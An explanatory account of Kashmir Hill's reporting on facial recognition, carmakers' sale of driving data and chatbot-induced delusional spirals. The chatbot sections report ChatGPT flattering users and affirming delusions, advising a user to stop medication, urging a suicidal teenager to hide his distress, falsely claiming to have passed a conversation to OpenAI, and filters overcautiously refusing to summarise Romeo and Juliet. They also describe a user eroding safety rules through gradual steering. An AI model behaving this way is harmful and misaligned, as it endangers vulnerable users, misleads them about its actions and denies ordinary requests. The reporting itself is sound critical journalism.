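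Clearview's software was involved in the case of another Black man, Randal Quran Reid of Atlanta, whose name the Fresh Air transcript spells "Randall Reed". Thieves had used a stolen credit card to buy designer handbags from consignment shops in and around New Orleans. Investigators ran a surveillance still through Clearview, Reid's face came up, and Louisiana issued a warrant for him. The day after Thanksgiving in 2022, officers in several police cars stopped him on his way to his mother's house. He told them he had never been to Louisiana.

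Reid spent about a week in jail waiting for Georgia to send him to Louisiana. His family's lawyer in New Orleans went to one of the shops, asked for the footage and saw that the suspect looked very much like Reid. A detective confirmed that the police had used facial recognition. The defence then sent photographs and a video of Reid's face to the police, and the charges were dropped.

The software contributed to this by rating the wrong man as a close match. Such mistakes are hard to avoid in a very large database. If a program confused two strangers only once in every 100 million comparisons, a search of 30 billion photographs would still return about 300 pictures of the wrong people. Some would look a lot like the suspect, because the program selects similar faces.

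The police made the more serious error, because they treated a resemblance as an identification. They could have compared Reid with the footage more carefully, or checked whether he had been in Louisiana. Hill attributes failures like this to automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's judgment and so investigate less.

A witness does not always catch a mistaken match. In Williams's case, a security contractor picked him out of a set of photographs, but she had seen the thief only on video. She could confirm only that Williams resembled the person in the video, which the software had already found. In 2024 Detroit settled with Williams and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone based on a match alone, or on a match followed only by a photo line-up.

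In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a suit against a detective accused of relying solely on a facial recognition match to identify a check fraud suspect. The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The suit has not gone to trial.

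Facial recognition can also do harm when it identifies people correctly. In December 2022, Hill and her colleague Corey Kilgannon reported that the owner of Madison Square Garden was using the technology to keep out lawyers from about 90 firms that had sued the company. The company had taken the lawyers' photographs from the firms' websites. Hill bought tickets to a game and went with one of the banned lawyers, who was not working on any case against the Garden. A guard stopped them within a minute of their entering. The company does not use facial recognition at its Chicago theatre because Illinois law prevents it.

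### "Your Face Belongs to Us"

Random House published Hill's book about Clearview in September 2023. When she first heard of the company, she assumed a technical mastermind was behind it, but she never found one. She concluded, as she put it in The Markup's *Face Scanning and the Freedom to "Be Stupid In Public"* (2023), that Clearview's breakthrough was ethical rather than technological, in that the company was willing to do what others had not been.

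Her main evidence is that Google and Facebook had built the technology earlier. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chairman, said in 2011 that face search was the one technology the company had built and decided to withhold. Hill also saw a video of Facebook engineers in a conference room with a smartphone fixed to the brim of a baseball cap. When the man wearing it turned to look at someone, the phone called out that person's name.

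The book traces the technology back to the early 1960s, when the CIA secretly paid computer scientists in what is now Silicon Valley to build a face recognition system. The system did not work very well, and the researchers tested it only on white men. The technology improved this century with faster computers, better machine learning and an enormous supply of digital photographs. Hill interviewed many of the people involved and found that each had assumed someone later in the process would deal with the consequences for society.

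The book also covers Clearview's origins in more detail than her first article did. Ton-That attended the 2016 Republican convention with the right-wing activist Charles Johnson, and there they met Peter Thiel, who became the company's first investor. An early version of the product, called Smart Checker, helped keep left-wing activists out of a party for Donald Trump's inauguration. When the founders pitched to the Hungarian government, they mentioned this and said they had tuned the software to spot people connected with the philanthropist George Soros. Ton-That now says he is apolitical.

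Six months before the Times article, Clearview demonstrated the app to Democratic state attorneys general in a private box at a Rolling Stones concert. Some found it creepy, but none opened an investigation. Hill thinks people who see such a tool for the first time often assume it already existed.

The phrase "ethical breakthrough" is a little too generous to Google and Facebook, because Hill reports that they also thought the product might be illegal. Large, wealthy companies have more to fear from an Illinois lawsuit than a start-up does. If the companies held back out of conscience, one unscrupulous newcomer was enough to end that restraint, but if they feared lawsuits, stronger laws might restore it. Hill's proposals fit the second explanation better. She points out that Americans passed laws against wiretaps and hidden microphones, which is why most surveillance cameras do not record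 sound.

The problem is no longer limited to Clearview. PimEyes, a search engine that anyone can use, identified one of Hill's Times colleagues who was wearing a Covid mask. Hill has said it made her think of the subject of her 2021 story on online slander, a woman who posted defamatory claims about hundreds of people over a grudge from a job in the 1990s. Such a person could use a face search to pursue a stranger who had annoyed her on the subway.

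The New Statesman's review called Hill "dogged" and suggested that Clearview might have stayed hidden longer if the memo had reached another reporter. The book made the shortlist for the Royal Society's 2024 science book prize, which went to *A City on Mars*. Her work for the Times in 2020 had already won the CSAW Cyber Journalism Award and an innovation award from the business journalists' society SABEW.

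### Cars that report on their drivers

Hill continued to cover people harmed by data they barely knew a company had. In 2022 she wrote about a San Francisco father who photographed his son's infection for a doctor. Google then reported him for child abuse and did not restore his account even after the police cleared him.

Her investigation of carmakers, published on 11 March 2024, started with insurance bills. Kenn Dahl, a careful driver near Seattle, had leased a Chevrolet Bolt, and in 2022 his premium rose by 21 percent. An insurance agent told him that a report from the data broker LexisNexis was one reason. Dahl asked for his file and got 258 pages listing 640 trips that he and his wife had made in six months, with the times, distances and every instance of speeding, hard braking or sharp acceleration. The file did not include where they had gone.

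The trip records came from General Motors, which makes Chevrolets. GM cars sent driving data to the company through its OnStar internet service. GM passed the data to LexisNexis and another broker, Verisk. LexisNexis used it to calculate a risk score that insurers could buy when they set a customer's price. Honda, Kia and Hyundai also offered features that rated people's driving and could feed data to brokers.

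GM promoted its version, Smart Driver, as a way to become a better driver, with digital badges for good habits. The company said customers had agreed to take part. But someone who signed up for driving tips had little reason to expect a higher insurance bill, and some owners said they had never knowingly signed up. Hill was one of them. She and her husband had bought a Chevrolet, a dealership had enrolled them, and their trips were in his LexisNexis file.

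On 22 March, eleven days after the article, GM said it had stopped sharing the data with the two brokers. Clearview has never backed down that quickly. One likely reason is that GM was selling information about its own customers, who could buy another brand next time, whereas the people in Clearview's database are not its customers.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, accused GM in January 2025 of using a misleading enrolment process and of selling precise location data as well as driving records. A year later it finalised a settlement, which does not bind other carmakers. The settlement bars GM for five years from giving either kind of data to consumer reporting agencies, the legal category that covers brokers like LexisNexis. For twenty years GM must also get drivers' consent before it collects most data from their cars, and let them see and delete what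 it holds.

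## Chatbots and Hill's present role, 2024 to 2026

People deliberately tell chatbots, which are programs that hold conversations by generating text, far more about themselves than General Motors collected from people as they drove. Hill's reporting on chatbots has mostly been about what people get in return for sharing this information.

Hill first tried AI tools on herself. In autumn 2024 she took a "decision holiday" and for a week let them decide what she ate and wore, what she did with her children and what colour to paint her office. The stakes were low because she knew when the experiment would end and could tell when the advice was bad. Several people she wrote about the following year could no longer recognise bad advice.

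In January 2025 Hill wrote about a married nursing student, whom she called Ayrin, who had been dating OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, and had named it Leo. Hill later said on the podcast The Jordan Harbinger Show that Ayrin's husband didn't mind and thought of it as an interactive erotic novel. ChatGPT could process only a limited amount of conversation, so Ayrin lost the Leo she knew whenever a conversation reached the limit. Although the couple were trying to save money, she upgraded from the $20 monthly subscription to the $200 one. When she mentioned her bank balance, ChatGPT replied that the upgrade was "worth the hit to your wallet".

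OpenAI's rules at the time banned erotic conversation, but Ayrin got around them by gradually steering the chatbot toward it. Hill noticed that the safeguards weakened as a conversation went on. She also worried about the power such an attachment gives a company, which could adjust the chatbot to recommend a product or a political view.

### The June article

After Ayrin's story, Hill began hearing from people who had gone through something closer to a manic episode. Some believed they had uncovered a groundbreaking theory, and others believed they could talk to spirits. She reported several cases on 13 June 2025 in "They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling".

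Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, had found ChatGPT useful at work before he asked it whether reality was a simulation. Over the following weeks, it reinforced his suspicion that he was trapped in a false world. It told him to give up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication and to take more ketamine. It also said he could fly from the top of a 19-storey building if he completely believed he could. The delusion lifted after he asked follow-up questions, according to the newsletter article *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*.

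Another user felt unseen in her marriage and asked ChatGPT whether it could reach spirits, as a Ouija board is supposed to. She came to believe it had put her in touch with a being from another realm who was her true partner, and her marriage ended. A third user, a man diagnosed with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, fell in love with a character that ChatGPT played. Police shot him dead after he charged at them with a knife.

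In each of these conversations the chatbot was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with its user and flatter them. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often rate agreement highly. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), which Hill's article prompted, describes how OpenAI made the problem worse that spring. The company added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Expert testers reported that the new version "felt slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it on 25 April because users in trials liked it. The company withdrew it four days later.

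That update cannot explain everything, since Torres's worst conversations took place in May, after OpenAI withdrew it. OpenAI told Hill that ChatGPT could feel more personal than earlier technologies, "especially for vulnerable individuals", and that the company was working to reduce the ways the chatbot might unintentionally reinforce "existing, negative behavior".

Hill's critics questioned whether ChatGPT had caused delusions or only worsened existing ones. The article opened with Torres's statement that ChatGPT had distorted his sense of reality and almost killed him. Gruber (2025), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, agreed that the chatbot's answers had fed Torres's delusions, but found "zero evidence presented that ChatGPT caused them". He was right about the opening, because nobody can know from Torres's account whether he would have become ill anyway. But the article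 had good evidence that ChatGPT advised Torres to stop taking prescribed medication, and such advice can hurt someone whether or not the chatbot caused the delusions.

### Three weeks with Allan Brooks

In August, Hill and her Times colleague Dylan Freedman published an analysis that came closer to answering Gruber, because they had a complete transcript. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lives outside Toronto, had talked to ChatGPT for 300 hours over 21 days in May. He wrote about 90,000 words, and the chatbot wrote more than a million. The reporters followed the whole exchange and showed parts of it to AI researchers, a psychiatrist and the mathematician Terence Tao.

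The conversation began when Brooks's eight-year-old son asked him to watch a video about the number pi. Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain pi and, later in the conversation, remarked that mathematics ought to include time in its numbers. ChatGPT called this brilliant and suggested naming the theory. Over the next days it told him that his idea could transform logistics, and then that it could break the encryption that protects the internet, so he should warn the National Security Agency. Later it brought up a force-field vest and communicating with animals.

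Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time ChatGPT told him it was all real. When he objected that he hadn't finished high school, it replied that Leonardo da Vinci hadn't either and that outsiders make discoveries. He also asked his friends, who reasoned that the theory was probably true if such an intelligent machine believed in it.

Brooks's reality checks failed because a chatbot generates each reply from the conversation so far, so the answers he took for fresh opinions depended on its earlier flattery. Once hundreds of pages have treated a theory as real, a reply that does the same fits best, and training that rewards agreement also favors that reply.

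He began to doubt when nobody answered his emails to the authorities and to the astronomer who inspired the heroine of the film *Contact*. He stopped believing after he described the whole affair to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which put the chance that it was true near zero. Hill and Freedman later had Gemini and Anthropic's Claude take over the original conversation partway through, and both carried on much as ChatGPT had. The long conversation therefore mattered more here than which company's chatbot was continuing it.

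*An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025), published in Fortune, describes a separate study of the transcript by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher. Adler found that when Brooks tried to report what had happened, ChatGPT told him it had passed the conversation to OpenAI for review, though it had no means of doing so.

A transcript like this can show who first made each claim. Brooks made a vague remark about time, and ChatGPT introduced the ideas of genius, danger and riches. The transcript is much weaker evidence of Brooks's mental state. The psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of it saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, but the therapist Brooks consulted afterwards told Hill that he was not mentally ill. Brooks has since found company in a support group for people with similar experiences, according to Michigan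 Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026).

### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in Orange County, California, died by suicide in April 2025. Hill went there to interview his parents, siblings and friends, none of whom had realised how much he was suffering. His father got into Adam's phone looking for an explanation and found it in ChatGPT, rather than in the text messages or social media where he had expected it.

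Adam had told ChatGPT for months that life felt meaningless, and later that he was thinking of killing himself. The chatbot had evidently detected the danger, because it repeatedly referred him to a crisis line, but it also kept the conversation going. Adam once wrote that he wanted his family to notice and stop him. ChatGPT discouraged him from letting them see and told him to talk about it with the chatbot instead. Hill called this the worst exchange she had read.

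The Times published her article on 26 August, the day Adam's parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death. According to figures Harbinger read on the podcast, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times. The second number would include the crisis-line messages, so it is less damning than it sounds. OpenAI denied responsibility in court that November, saying that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Even if it did, such warnings do little good when the chatbot then advises a boy to hide his distress from his family.

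On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that in long exchanges "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". Ayrin had used this weakness to get around the ban on erotic conversation. The company announced parental controls, including alerts when a teenager appeared to be in crisis, and said it would send sensitive conversations to a slower version of ChatGPT that it considered safer. It also made its filters so strict that for a while ChatGPT refused to summarise *Romeo and Juliet*, Hill said.

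After these changes, ChatGPT still talked as if it were a person, a design choice Hill examined in another article. She quoted the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who has argued for decades against making computers seem human. FlowingData's *Trouble with AI chatbots that mimic people* links to Hill's article.

### Inside OpenAI

Until November 2025, Hill's chatbot articles had relied mainly on users and their transcripts. That month, she and her colleague Jennifer Valentino-DeVries published "What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality", based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

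They reported that OpenAI had tested several versions of its April update, and that users were more likely to return daily to the one it chose. The team that checks the chatbot's manner had objected to that version. By October the company had a safer model, but the head of ChatGPT told employees the safer model was not connecting with users. He declared a "Code Orange" and set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

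Growth targets are ordinary in consumer businesses, and the article did not show that anyone at OpenAI wanted users to become deluded. Hill told Harbinger that the company had "inadvertently" built something that exploits psychological vulnerabilities. But the employees' accounts did suggest why the problem might return after each repair, since people may use a chatbot less if it contradicts them more.

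### How common the harm is

The November article reported nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The count is a minimum because most people in a crisis never contact a newspaper, so dividing it by ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users would produce a meaningless rate.

ChatGPT was telling distressed users to email Hill, recommending her as "empathetic" and "grounded", according to The Decoder's *NYT reporter says ChatGPT is steering users who are losing touch*. This brought her cases that other reporters would have missed, but made her sample even less random. That is a good reason to be careful with her observation that men tend to have delusions about science and women about spirits.

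OpenAI, which has access to far more chatbot conversations than any reporter, estimated in October 2025 that in a given week 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. With the 800 million weekly users the company then claimed, those percentages come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. OpenAI also said that an update had reduced the rate of unsatisfactory replies in such conversations by 65 to 80 percent, by its own measure.

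These figures show how many troubled people talk to ChatGPT, but not how many it has harmed. The World Health Organization estimates that schizophrenia affects about one person in 300, so a random group of 800 million would include well over two million people with the illness even if chatbots had never existed. Signs this rare are also hard to count. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged just one healthy user in 2,000, those errors would account for about 400,000 of the 560,000. To measure the harm, researchers would have to follow similar people who do and don't use chatbots heavily, or at least see how users' messages change over time. Outsiders mostly lack the records for this. Wong's *The Chatbot-Delusion Crisis* describes how MIT researchers, without privileged access to such records, tried to map how these breakdowns might unfold.

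The popular name for the problem, "AI psychosis", is not a formal diagnosis and may be the wrong term. According to Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, people in the cases that the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and his team analysed had clear delusions, but not the hallucinations or disordered thoughts expected in a chronic psychotic disorder. The computer scientist Stevie Chancellor told the magazine that AI can start the downward spiral but does not create the biological conditions that make someone prone to delusions. Hill's phrase, "delusional spiral", is better because it describes what happens in the conversation and leaves the diagnosis open. Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) also uses it.

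The Times, which publishes Hill's articles, is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. The best reassurance against bias is that The Wall Street Journal, whose owner licenses its journalism to OpenAI, found the same pattern. In July 2025 Julie Jargon profiled Jacob Irwin, a man with autism who went to hospital with psychosis after ChatGPT persuaded him that he had made a scientific breakthrough. Her colleagues Sam Schechner and Sam Kessler then collected conversations that users had left public online, so they did not have to rely on people who came forward. They repeatedly found chatbots reinforcing similar delusions. The Journal later linked a murder-suicide in Connecticut to ChatGPT and another man's death to Gemini.

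*The Dangerous Consequences of Chatbot Delusions*, the Online News Association's description of the Journal's awards entry, calls the newspaper's August study of the public logs the first mainstream deep dive into the subject. Hill's article came out nearly two months earlier, in June.

### "I Got Slopped"

In July 2026 Hill published an article about an AI-generated biography of her that had been published without her knowledge. An acquaintance had texted to ask why she had never mentioned the book. Hill found "The Biography of Kashmir Hill" on Amazon, where it had been on sale since August 2025. It had no reviews, so she wrote one asking to speak to the author.

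Hill's editor paid $26.99 for the hardcover. Daring Fireball's *Apple Books and Amazon Are Lousy With AI-Generated Books* quotes Hill as writing that it "is 90 pages long and should be shorter". The book mixed facts available online, such as where she grew up, with remarks that would fit almost anybody. It also described her elaborate coffee-making ritual at great length, which was wrong because her husband makes the coffee.

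According to NextDraft's *Expanding the Bio Sphere*, the subtitle of her article included the question of who was behind "all this drivel". Some of these books come from people who produce them in bulk. Hill spoke to a man who had commissioned print editions of hundreds of them. Software writes the text in minutes and printing is cheap, so a title can make money even if hardly anyone buys it.

Two business school professors had gathered data on 10 million books published on Amazon over five years. In a passage of her article that FlowingData quotes, Hill wrote that they found the number of new e-books had risen from about 100,000 a month in 2022 to more than 300,000 at the end of 2025. Amazon said its own figures did not show that much growth but would not share them. The professors had expected romance to attract the most machine-written books, but nonfiction did. Buyers rated AI-assisted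 books lower than others, but the professors still considered them a positive development because they sold, if modestly.

That conclusion follows if sales are the measure, but it leaves out the subject of a false biography, who neither buys nor sells the book. The professors' figures also cover all new e-books, so some of the growth may have come from human writers.

Amazon allows AI-generated books unless they are dreadful. It removed a biography of the activist Charlie Kirk that became a best seller after his killing in September 2025, but only after dozens of buyers wrote scathing reviews, according to Pixel Envy's *Amazon Will Print Book-Length A.I. Gibberish on Demand*. A check that relies on buyers' complaints misses books that nobody reads. The biography of Hill was on the site for nearly a year without a complaint, and anyone looking up a fact about her could have used it.

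### Honors and job title

Hill was one of three finalists in the explanatory category of the 2026 Gerald Loeb Awards, a leading American prize for business journalism, for "A.I. Delusions". Roush (2026) reported in August, in *Finalists named for 2026 Loebs*, that the nomination is in her name alone. The organisers scheduled the winners' announcement for 8 October.

SABEW's *2025 Best in Business Awards* lists the Journal's chatbot investigation as the winner of the technology award for large newsrooms and does not name Hill. The Journal was also a finalist for technology reporting in the 2026 Online Journalism Awards. The Times was a finalist in other categories, but the Online News Association's *Congratulations to the finalists of the 2026 Online Journalism Awards* (2026) lists only newsrooms, so it does not show that Hill was honored.

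Hill's position at the Times is features writer, and WBUR (2025), KQED's *Your AI Chatbot Is Designed to Keep You Talking* and PEN America all describe her that way. In 2025 the radio station WTOP and the Atlantic podcast Galaxy Brain called her a technology reporter, which is a fair description of her work and one she used for herself on Harbinger's podcast.
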